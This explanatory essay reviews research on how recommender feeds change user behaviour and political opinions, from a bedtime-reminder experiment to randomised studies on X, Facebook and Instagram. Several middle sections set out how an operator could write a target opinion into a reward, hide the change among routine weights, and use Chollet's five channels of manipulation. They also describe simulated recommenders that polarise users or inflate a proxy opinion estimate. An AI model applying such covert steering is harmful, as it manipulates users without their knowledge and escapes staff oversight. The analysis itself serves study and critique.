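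From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of its users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, so the campaign altered at most one in 400. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 boosted users with 100,000 others. About 18.5% of the boosted users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

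The campaign was supposed to reduce late-night use, but it increased it.

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks |
| Watching live streams | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign caused the increase, but the reason is less clear. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some people too little celebrity content to gather the data needed to detect that they wanted more. In their account, the boost exposed these people to more of it, they responded, and the recommender updated its estimates of their preferences.

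Several findings fit this account. The effect outlasted the boost and did not appear in live streams, which are outside the video recommender. The categories that had appeared most often alongside celebrity content before the campaign gained the most space in the feed afterwards. People also watched a larger share of what the feed offered in almost every category. If the reminders had merely advertised celebrities, one would expect an especially large increase for related videos.

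Other findings fit less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6% relative to its earlier level, while the share for games rose by 3.9%. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at night could itself have changed the mix. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest updates for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to rule out chance. The researchers could not observe the recommender's internal updates directly, and they acknowledge that the videos may have strengthened people's attachment to the platform.

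They interpret this as the feed discovering a preference that people already had, rather than creating one. The experiment did not measure opinions. The campaign had nothing to do with news, but it reduced the share of recommendations going to current affairs by 1.3% of its earlier level over the following eight weeks.

### Selection through A/B tests

A company can also build long-term influence into a short-sighted ranker by keeping whichever ranking weights bring more people back. If one set of weights slowly makes readers more partisan, and partisan readers return more often, the company may keep that set even though its engineers see only the return rate. After many such tests, the feed could become good at changing people. This is an argument rather than a finding, and it applies to a company the mechanism that Krueger and colleagues demonstrated with population-based training.

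Large platforms have enough users to detect very small gains in the return rate. The sleep campaign also shows that a tiny change to a feed can alter use for weeks. A company that judged the campaign only by time in the app would have counted it as a success and kept it. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover unmet demand, but they note that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to sleep.

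But a test can select only for effects that appear before it ends. An eight-week test would miss a change in political opinion that takes three years to affect anyone's habits. Luo and colleagues warn that short tests miss slower effects of this kind. The groups in a test may also share a recommender that learns from all of them, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

A higher return rate can have many other causes, such as a faster app, better matching or fewer irritating posts. Selection favours influence over users only if the versions being tested differ in how they change people, and if that difference affects return rates enough to stand out from the other causes. As with clickbait, a longer test can also work against harmful influence, because fewer users may return to a version that wears them out. Researchers would need companies' records of which changes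 they kept, along with surveys of the users in each group, to find out whether tests more often favour influence or work against it.

### What creators learn from the ranking

People who post also respond to the feed. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn from this what spreads, and the posts available to everyone gradually change.

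Suppose 100 people post on a network, and 20 of them post mostly about political quarrels. The ranking gives quarrels a larger audience, and each week 5% of the other posters switch to quarrels. After ten weeks, 52 of the 100 are posting about them. If Dana then changes to a chronological feed, about half of it will still be quarrels, assuming that everyone posts equally often. An experiment that gave her a chronological feed and her neighbour a ranked one would miss this effect, because both feeds draw on the same changed supply of posts. As Clementson points out, feeds could therefore be seriously harming the supply of information even though results on whether they persuade individuals are mixed.

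Creators do seem to adapt. X's label for posts that fish for replies suggests that some people write them. But people can also see their likes and follower counts on a feed without ranking, and may try to raise them there too. Measuring how much ranking adds would require comparing what people post under different ranking rules, for long enough that they notice what works.

Popularity can build on itself even if no creator changes anything. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, describes an economic model in which users' behaviour determines which posts rank highly, and the ranking determines which posts other users see. In that model, giving more weight to likes or reshares spreads more misinformation.

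### Drift as a by-product, influence because it pays

Jiang and colleagues also tested a recommender that ignores how much the user likes an item now and picks the items to which the user's interest responds most strongly. Of the recommenders they tested, it pushed interests to extremes fastest. But some of the interests it acted on fell, and a user who has lost interest doesn't click, which counts against their claim that it maximises long-term engagement. A system that planned for clicks would need to choose items in which the user's interest was likely to rise as well as change quickly.

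If showing an item had no effect on people, the recommender that picks by speed of change would have no basis for choosing, but the ranker that uses current interest would make the same choices as before. The ranker therefore does not exploit user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, however far its users drift.

The difference also affects where users end up. Dana's one-step app pushed her towards politics because of a lucky click. With different luck, it would have pushed her towards science, regardless of which topic would bring more clicks over the years. A well-trained RL system with a long horizon would compare the two outcomes and steer her towards the one that brings more clicks. For the one-step app, exploring science early corrects a mistake about what Dana likes. For the RL system, it also provides evidence of what she could come to like.

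## What would it take to steer users towards a chosen opinion?

A reward for clicks alone favours whichever outlook goes with the most clicking, so an operator who cares what Dana ends up believing has to write that opinion into the reward. Suppose her city is deciding whether to extend its tram line, and the company behind her news app wants her to support the extension. Her opinion is a number from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour). A simple reward is then

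reward = E − w(ô − o*)²

E is her engagement during a visit, ô is the app's estimate of her opinion, and o* is the target opinion, here 1. The weight w sets how much engagement the company will give up to bring her opinion closer to the target.

With w at zero, the app maximises engagement, and her view of trams matters only if it affects her clicking. Once w is above zero, changing her opinion affects the reward even if she clicks just as often afterwards. Because the formula squares the distance between her opinion and the target, a shift of a given size adds more to the reward when she starts further away. With w = 1, moving her from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.19, while moving her from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.01. The app therefore gains much more from winning over people who are neutral or opposed than from turning a strong supporter into a fanatic.

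The app estimates Dana's opinion from what she does or writes, chooses articles, records her response, revises the estimate and chooses again.

### Estimating what someone thinks

Clicks are the most plentiful evidence of a user's opinion. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, assume that a reader clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, where the position is 1 for an article in favour and −1 for one against. A mild supporter at 0.3 would click on 65% of the favourable articles. Real clicks don't follow this rule so neatly, as Alice and Bob showed. Even if they did, the app would have to show Dana about 350 favourable articles to estimate her opinion to within 0.1, and those articles might change her opinion in the meantime.

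A group's average opinion is easier to estimate than one person's opinion. If 350 readers have similar opinions, one article each gives the same precision for their average. The company can therefore learn which articles tend to move readers like Dana without knowing exactly where she stands. Chollet likewise argued in *What worries me about AI* that large groups can be more predictable than individuals, because adding up the data evens out individual quirks. He also wrote that such data makes it possible to predict how someone will vote while they are still undecided. To support this stronger claim, predictions would have to be more accurate than guesses based on the person's age, home town and past votes.

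An app could also infer people's opinions from what they write, but people don't always write what they think. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that some models of opinion include people whose public statements differ from their private beliefs. If Dana's friends all support the tram, she may praise it online but vote against it.

Some recent systems describe each user in words. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained to summarise LinkedIn members from their profiles, searches and other activity on the site. A larger model uses the summary to predict how the member will respond to new job adverts, for example whether they will apply, and the small model gets a higher reward when the prediction is right.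 Without a length penalty, the summaries grew rapidly because longer ones tended to get higher rewards. The penalty held them to about 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

This system deals with jobs and doesn't try to change anyone. But the same method could produce a sentence about Dana's politics, and the training would reward that sentence if it helped to predict her clicks, even if it was wrong about her. For example, "Opposes the tram" might predict her clicks well if she reads every article against it to argue with her brother.

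Emotions are even harder to check. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users for 30 days and sorted the daily records into five clusters. They labelled the cluster with heavy scrolling and little watching "stressed", and the one with a burst of likes and shares "excited". They then trained a model to predict the labels. Such a model can reproduce the labelling rules very accurately without showing how a real person feels.

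The recommender switches to RL when a user's negative state persists, and its reward favours recovery. It therefore has a target for the user's state of mind, which is well meant but depends partly on engagement. A sharp drop in engagement also counts as stress, while "happy" means frequent interaction and steady viewing. The system could label a user as stressed for putting the phone down to go for a walk, and could be rewarded for bringing them back.

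An opinion target has the same weakness, because the reward contains the estimate ô, not the opinion itself. Suppose the app estimates support for the tram from clicks on favourable articles. It could raise its score without changing anyone's view by giving those articles more enticing headlines. Adding an opinion target introduces this risk, since ordinary recommenders, as Kasirzadeh and Evans pointed out, make no explicit estimate of opinions that they could corrupt.

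### How far repetition can move an opinion

A common model treats each new opinion as a weighted average:

next opinion = (1 − a − b) × current + a × content + b × original

Here a is the pull of the content and b is the pull of the opinion Dana started with. Rossi and colleagues use this rule with different letters. If the content stays the same, her opinion settles at

(a × content + b × original)/(a + b)

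Suppose a user's opinion starts at 0 and she sees only articles at 1. Here a is the strength of the articles' pull on her opinion, and b is the strength of the pull back to her original view. With a = b = 0.02, her opinion levels off at 0.5. If b is 0.08 instead, it levels off at 0.2. Showing her more of the same articles then has no effect, because the two pulls cancel out. In the first case, she gets halfway to her limit after about 17 articles. If the app then switches to balanced articles, she drifts back at the same rate.

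Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, prove a version of this limit for a whole network. They treat the recommender as one more user whose opinion everyone hears, and ask how far it could manipulate the others, for example with political propaganda. Users' opinions can settle no higher than they would if the recommender always showed the most favourable content, and no lower than if it always showed the least favourable.

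In this model, an operator who cares only about the target doesn't need RL. The best policy is to show the strongest favourable content every time, and a newspaper could do that without observing its readers. Learning helps only if people respond in more complicated ways, for example if strong content puts them off.

The limit holds only if b always pulls Dana back towards her original opinion. Suppose instead that this anchor moves 1% of the way towards her current opinion after each article, as she gets used to her new view and forgets why she held the old one. With a = b = 0.02, her opinion no longer stops at 0.5. It reaches 0.9 after a little over 400 articles and keeps approaching 1. Any steady movement of the anchor has the same effect, but at a different speed. Researchers could easily mistake a slow-moving anchor for a fixed one in a study that lasts a few weeks.

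Rival sources also limit how far Dana's opinion moves. If a friend who stays at 0 pulls on her with a weight of 0.02, her limit falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But if the friend uses the same app and responds as she does, they both settle at 0.5, because the friend's opinion moves along with hers. An operator who steers a whole town therefore meets less resistance per person than one who steers a few scattered residents.

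### The price in engagement

To see how much engagement the app loses by pursuing the target, we need a rule for engagement. Sprenger and colleagues assume that people engage most with content close to their own opinion, and subtract the squared distance between the two. For Dana, this gives E = 1 − (content − opinion)². The table shows the constant content that maximises the long-run reward when her opinion starts at 0, the target is 1, a = 0.02 and the app knows her opinion exactly.

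| Weight w | Content (b = 0.02) | Final opinion | Engagement | Content (b = 0.08) | Final opinion | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The app gives up a quarter of its engagement to move a weakly attached reader halfway to the chosen opinion. If she is strongly attached, it gives up almost two thirds and moves her a fifth of the way. At low weights, the app mostly leaves the strongly attached reader alone, since the small change in her opinion isn't worth the lost clicks.

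At the bottom right of the table, the reward is 0.36 − 4 × 0.8², or about −2.2 per visit, while a user who has quit brings in 0. Unless the operator adds a penalty for losing users, the app has a perverse incentive to drive this reader away rather than continue persuading her.

The change is more abrupt when every article takes one of two sides, as in the model by Rossi and colleagues. In one of their examples, a = b = 0.15 and the reader starts at 0.30, mildly in favour. Always showing her favourable articles brings her to 0.65, and she clicks on 82.5% of them. Always showing her hostile ones brings her to −0.35, and she clicks on 67.5%. An operator with a target of 1 would lose no clicks, because the favourable feed already gets more of them. Switching to the hostile feed to pursue a target of −1 would lower the click rate by 15 percentage points. If the app had to choose between these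 two feeds, raising w with a target of −1 would change nothing until w reached about 0.065, when the whole feed would switch from favourable to hostile.

The engagement-driven recommender in Rossi and colleagues' study usually ends up on one side even without an opinion target, because it shows whichever side has had the better click rate and tries the other 5% of the time. Under their formula, the reader who started at 0.30 would end up at about 0.6 if the favourable side takes the lead, and at about −0.3 if the hostile side does. Luck in the early clicks can decide which side leads. An opinion target would remove that luck, but it would add almost nothing for a reader already heading for 0.6.

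Sprenger and colleagues describe a case in which a recommender rewarded only for engagement behaves as if it had an opinion target. Their network has five moderate users and one radical who never changes his mind and whom the others ignore. The recommender must show everyone the same item. A version that can predict how opinions will change shows content that leans towards the radical, because the moderates will move and he won't. In the long run, this brings everyone's opinions closer together, so one item suits them all better. Compared with a version that matches the current average opinion, the predictive version reduced the mismatch between content and opinions by 57% and moved opinions 24.9% further on average.

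A personalised feed could avoid this by giving the radical his own articles. The planner also relied on exact data about everyone's opinions and who influences whom, which Sprenger and colleagues say is practically impossible to obtain. In 1,000 other simulations, with random networks of 20 users, planning brought only marginal gains. The average user's opinion shifted by 0.5% in the sparsest networks, although the largest shift exceeded 92%. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would otherwise have held, so on the study's scale from 0 to 1, a move from 0.04 to 0.077 would count as a shift of over 92%.

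### A target that protects users, or the operator

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, also offers a way to limit such effects. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) rewards a recommender for matching users' opinions and penalises it for moving users away from what they would have thought without it. It adds penalties for extreme opinions, for strong recommendations and for treating neighbours in the network very differently.

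Their engagement term multiplies opinion by recommendation, so it grows as both become more extreme in the same direction. For one user and one topic, opinions are sure to settle if

(weight on extremity + weight on departure) > (weight on engagement)²/(4 × weight on strong recommendations)

With an engagement weight of 2 and a weight of 1 on strong recommendations, the left side of the condition must exceed 1. If the operator doubles the engagement weight, the left side must exceed 4. When the condition fails, the problem may have no best solution, and opinions in the model can grow without limit. Real opinions can't grow without limit, but the result identifies objectives that don't limit how far a recommender pushes them.

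The departure penalty has the same formula as the opinion target at the start of this section, except that the users' undisturbed opinions take the place of o*. The stability condition depends only on the weights, so it would still hold if an operator replaced those opinions with its own. Proving that a feed is stable therefore doesn't show that it leaves users' opinions alone.

The undisturbed opinion is also hard to know, since nobody can observe what Dana would have thought without the feed. Mariano and Frasca calculate it from their model of how people influence each other. Their follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), again uses the match between opinions and recommendations as a stand-in for engagement. It examines how well a recommender performs when its control rules are more local to each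 part of the network.

### Training with a target in the reward

Chen, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System*, trained an RL system with almost exactly the squared-distance reward, but gave it to outsiders instead of the operator. Two "propagators" post opinions on a network of eight simulated users. Their reward falls as the squared distance between the users' opinions on three subjects and a chosen set of values grows. The recommender has no target; it treats the propagators like any other account and only connects people with similar views.

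After training, the propagators brought all eight users close to the target within 20 steps. The average deviation was 0.09 or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how the recommender measured similarity. A simpler search method that combined and mutated sequences of posts left deviations of 0.14 and 0.16, but used about a tenth as many rounds of computation.

Their success is unsurprising. The users adopt an average of the opinions they see and have no attachment to their original views (b is 0), so nothing stops them short of the target. The similarity threshold was also low enough for nearly all users to see the opinions of nearly all others. The starting opinions were Yelp ratings of local businesses. The useful part of the experiment is its setup, in which an outside group exploits a recommender whose operator has no political aim.

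*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis, sets a harder test, with simulated users who can resist and leave. Their beliefs run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. An article shifts a user's belief in proportion to d(1 − d²), where d is the distance between the article's slant and the belief. Articles less than 1 away pull the user towards their slant, most strongly at a distance of about 0.58, while those further away push the user in the opposite direction. A user at −0.3 who sees an article at 1 therefore moves further left, so a system designed to move this user to the right has to do it in stages. Users also become easier to influence as they click more, which represents growing trust in the platform. They may quit after seeing too many articles they don't want.

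The thesis avoids having to estimate users' opinions. The polarising version of its recommender earns a point for each click on a far-left or far-right article and nothing for other clicks. It receives only the last 100 articles and whether the user clicked on each one. Since users rarely click on articles far from their beliefs, the recommender would earn more points if those beliefs became more extreme.

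The recommender learned to show moderate users moderate articles until they were clicking regularly, then more extreme ones. It also showed some far-left articles to users who leaned right, which pushed them further right. Most users who stayed ended up with beliefs near −0.8 or 0.8, but close to 50% of centrists quit. A depolarising version, which earned points only for clicks on moderate articles, moved beliefs towards the middle but stopped at about −0.25 and 0.25. By then users were already clicking on articles that earned points, so moving them further earned nothing more.

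The click rule is an assumption made without real data, so the 50% is not a forecast for any platform. The stopping points are more instructive, because they show that a system trained on a substitute for the target optimizes the substitute and stops where going further no longer increases its reward.

### Chollet's five channels

Chollet's essay lists five ways a social feed could push someone towards a chosen view. It could show the view next to signs of a group the person belongs to, so that holding it feels like loyalty. It could show friends' posts that support the view more often than those that don't, which makes the view look more common than it is. It could find out which arguments have moved similar people and use those. When the person posts something against the view, the feed could show it to people who will attack them for it, and when they post something that supports it, the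 feed could show it to people who will praise them.

These last two go beyond the usual description of a recommender, in which the action is what the app shows Dana. Here the action is what the app shows other people, and Dana sees only their replies, so someone who examined her feed alone would find nothing odd.

Chollet calls such weaknesses exploits that nobody can ever patch, because they are part of how the human mind works. He expects repeated criticism to make people abandon a view, but Bail and others, whose research is behind Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, found that content from the opposing side can harden people's opinions. This doesn't refute Chollet, because reading opponents' posts is different from being attacked by them, but it does mean that an operator could not assume that hostile replies would push Dana in the intended direction.

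The case for personalised arguments is stronger in other areas than in politics. The thesis cites work by Matz and others, who used psychological targeting to influence what people bought. Changing sides on immigration may lose a person friends, which is not usually a risk when choosing a face cream. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots that learned to identify a susceptible 2% of users from their descriptions, but those users were simulated.

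### Four conditions for a dangerous product

According to Chollet, a product is a serious threat only if it meets most of four conditions: it both observes people and controls what they see; it is central to their lives, with typical users spending several hours a day on it; it has a social side; and its business gains from manipulating users and keeping them there longer. He thinks social networks meet all four, while most other products, such as Amazon's recommendations, don't.

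Observing users matters less than Chollet suggests if they respond as in the weighted-average model, where showing the same content every day works just as well, but it matters a great deal if they respond as in the thesis, where the wrong article at the wrong time pushes them away. Chollet accepts that a feed could still serve as classical propaganda without observing users, so the disagreement is about how much it adds to observe them and adjust the feed in response.

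Time spent on the product corresponds roughly to the number of steps in the model and to the share of a person's information that comes from one place. The share probably matters more. In the example with a = b = 0.02, Dana gets most of the way to her limit within 50 articles. More hours of similar reading don't raise that limit, but having fewer rival sources does.

Friends amplify a feed's influence on Dana when the feed controls which of them Dana hears from, and dilute it otherwise. Chollet writes that an impersonal feed has only a fraction of a social network's leverage. In simulations by Sprenger and colleagues, the recommender shifted users' opinions much less when users were more densely connected, because they also listened to one another.

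The business condition applies better to recommenders that maximise engagement than to those that target an opinion. A government that had taken over a platform could reward the recommender for moving users towards a chosen opinion, even if this lost money for years. Commercial incentives might even protect users from this kind of steering, since it reduces engagement.

### What operators and persuaders have done

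Operators have changed their rankings for purposes other than engagement, as X did when it favoured paying subscribers. The Chinese platform that boosted bedtime reminders came closer to targeting opinions, because it was trying to change what people did, but late-night use went up instead. The campaign had no feedback loop to correct it. A system rewarded for early bedtimes would have received low rewards within days and changed its recommendations.

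The most contested example concerns Elon Musk, who owns X. Engagement with his posts rose in July 2024, the month he endorsed Donald Trump for president, and observers disagree about whether X had changed its ranking to favour him. The endorsement and the attempt to assassinate Trump on the same day would have drawn attention to Musk's posts under any ranking. Even if X was proven to have boosted his posts, that would show only that an owner had enlarged his own audience, not that the feed was tracking readers' opinions and adjusting itself to change them, or that anyone had come to agree with him.

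Researchers who train language models to persuade have tested the other half of the problem. Their aim is to change what people say they believe, and they can ask people before and after, so they don't have to infer opinions from clicks. But the participants have agreed to read the model's arguments and see no rival posts on the screen, while a feed has to compete for attention each time. Large effects in a conversation would be a reason to worry about persuasive chatbots, but only randomised studies of feeds can measure the value of *a* for a news feed.

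### Slow results and talkative staff

Even with a good measure of opinion, an operator would have trouble learning what works. In the example with a = 0.02, one favourable article moves a neutral reader by 0.02. If readers' opinions typically differ from the average by about 0.5, the operator would need to survey about 9,800 readers in each of two groups to detect a shift that small by the usual statistical standards. Large platforms have enough users for this, but people answer surveys far less often than they click.

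Repeating the treatment makes its effect easier to detect. The thesis describes a method called advantage amplification, in which a system repeats the same action for several steps so that small effects add up. After 17 favourable articles in a row, the difference would be 0.25, and about 63 readers in each group would be enough to detect it. The operator would learn faster but could test fewer strategies, and readers might tire of the subject. The news would also change during the test, and if the tram broke down, both groups would turn against it.

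The people who build the system are another obstacle, because they have to label articles by their stance on the tram, write the target into the reward and check whether opinions are moving. Any of them could object, resign or talk to a journalist. Readable descriptions of users, like those at LinkedIn, would make the purpose easier for colleagues to spot.

A crude target takes much less work. The reward in the thesis differs from an ordinary click reward only in a list of seven numbers, one for each kind of political article. Setting five of them to zero turned a normal recommender into a polarising one. On a platform that already labels posts by political inclination, as X's 2025 code did, a few people with access to the settings could make a similar change. A colleague who saw the new numbers might mistake them for another routine adjustment to the weights.

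## How much do real feeds change what people think?

Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed in the summer of 2023 left some users with more conservative opinions than similar users who stayed on a chronological feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of about five to seven percentage points on the questions it highlights. The experiment is the best evidence so far that a real feed can change political opinions, which was only an assumption in the simulations. But taking the algorithm away did not move opinions back, and earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on opinions.

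### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The researchers used YouGov, a polling company, to recruit American adults who were on X at least several times a month. About three quarters already had the algorithmic "For you" feed. The rest had chosen the "Following" feed, which then showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed them. In all, 4,965 people finished. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. X took no part in the study.

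The researchers assigned people to a feed at random, regardless of which one they had used before. They could therefore measure both the effect of turning the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off, among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed.

| At the end of the study | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
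|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised the priority of Republican issues by 4.7 points. The 95% interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the real effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The intervals for the other two opinions are wider: 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump investigations and 1.8 to 13.0 for Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

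Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index. On this index, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Turning it off moved people by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that turned it off was three times as large, so too few participants can't explain this result. The reported figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 shift.

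Partisanship, meaning which party people say they belong to, did not change in either experiment. Neither did affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

Each person's priorities score could only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so a rise of 4.7 points is equivalent to one user in seven swapping one of three priorities for something like inflation, immigration or crime. The score reflects how much an issue matters to people, whereas the questions about Trump and Zelensky come closer to measuring opinions in the ordinary sense. The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so they can tell that two randomly formed groups ended up different, but not which individuals changed their minds.

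### The accounts people kept

The researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. News organisations wrote 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists wrote 27%, compared with 22%. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed and liberal posts about 3% more likely.

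People who moved to the algorithmic feed then began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not more liberal ones. The chronological feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows. Suppose the algorithm shows Dana an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. Gauthier and colleagues compared what the chronological feed would have shown both groups, and it contained 9.0 points more posts by conservative accounts for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5).

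Switching the algorithm off did not change which accounts people followed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a similar limit, in which a chronological feed can only redistribute attention among accounts the user has already engaged with. A study that removes the algorithm therefore tests whether people change when it is removed after it has already influenced whom they follow, rather than whether it changed them in the first place.

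The asymmetry may have other causes. Opinions may outlast the posts that caused them, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of followed accounts. The two experiments also involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute.

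The evidence that the algorithm changed opinions comes from a direct randomised comparison. The evidence that the change lasts is more indirect, because nobody in the study went onto the algorithm and then off it again. The table offers some support for a lasting change. On Zelensky, the three groups that had used the algorithm recently ended within a point of one another, and only the group that had stayed off it differed by more.

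### What the 2020 experiments tested

Before this study, the strongest argument against political effects came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. One team, led by Andrew Guess, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter by Milli and others, notes that Guess's team measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

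For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and others reduced the posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources between 24 September and 23 December 2020. They also found no effect on polarisation, in a sample of 23,377 people. Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or political advertisements and found no effect on polarisation either.

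These findings are compatible with the one from X. Guess's team only turned an algorithm off, for people who had long used it, and turning it off had no political effect on X either. The X experiment also tested turning the algorithm on, and that did have a political effect. This doesn't prove that turning on Facebook's algorithm would have changed anyone's opinions in 2020, because Facebook and X carry different material and no one has run that experiment on Facebook.

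Critics have also questioned the conditions of the Meta studies. Michael Wagner titled his 2023 comment on research of this kind "Independence by permission". A platform can change its ranking during an experiment without the researchers knowing, a problem that Gauthier and colleagues raise, citing a 2024 letter to *Science* by Bagchi and others. If a company toned down its normal feed around an election, the people who kept that feed would see milder posts than usual, and any harm the normal feed does would be harder to detect.

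Working without the platform also has drawbacks. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they used, and their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), which introduces a commentary by the political scientists Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen, points out that testing a platform's features usually requires the platform's collaboration, which rarely happens.

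Studies in which people leave a platform fit the explanation based on whom users follow, since leaving also cuts them off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, quitting lowered reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

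### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching users from one feed to another changes many things at once, but a ranking experiment can isolate the effect of one kind of post. Researchers can run such an experiment without the platform's help by using a browser extension. The extension intercepts the feed before it appears on the user's screen, sends it to the researchers' server and displays it in a new order.

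Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. These posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

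Both experiments had three days of normal use followed by seven days of treatment. One experiment, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half of them, which cut their exposure to those posts by 91%. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts that matched the participant's own side, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more ended 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

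Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing because the effects run in opposite directions, as predicted. When the researchers asked the same question inside the feed, the answers shifted by similar amounts. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

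Oddly, removing nine tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. Hostile posts from one's own side may have an especially strong effect, or the true effects may differ and the samples were too small to show it.

An earlier laboratory version had larger effects. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Jia and others showed people a fixed feed, and moving anti-democratic posts down lowered average partisan animosity from 74.8 to 69.3. The effect would probably be smaller in daily life, where people also read and hear many things outside the feed.

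In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer and broader test from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, each of which changed Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion or curiosity. Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. The other three each added one type of content, either news from credible outlets, posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, or political posts likely to interest both sides.

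Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. Participants felt slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side. Their support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not measurably change. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more per day on X.

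The polarisation result passed the usual 5% threshold, but Stray and colleagues had registered ten outcomes in advance. If the alternatives had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one passing. All five alternatives had effects in the same direction, which is reassuring, but only two of the effects were statistically significant individually. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might get a larger effect.

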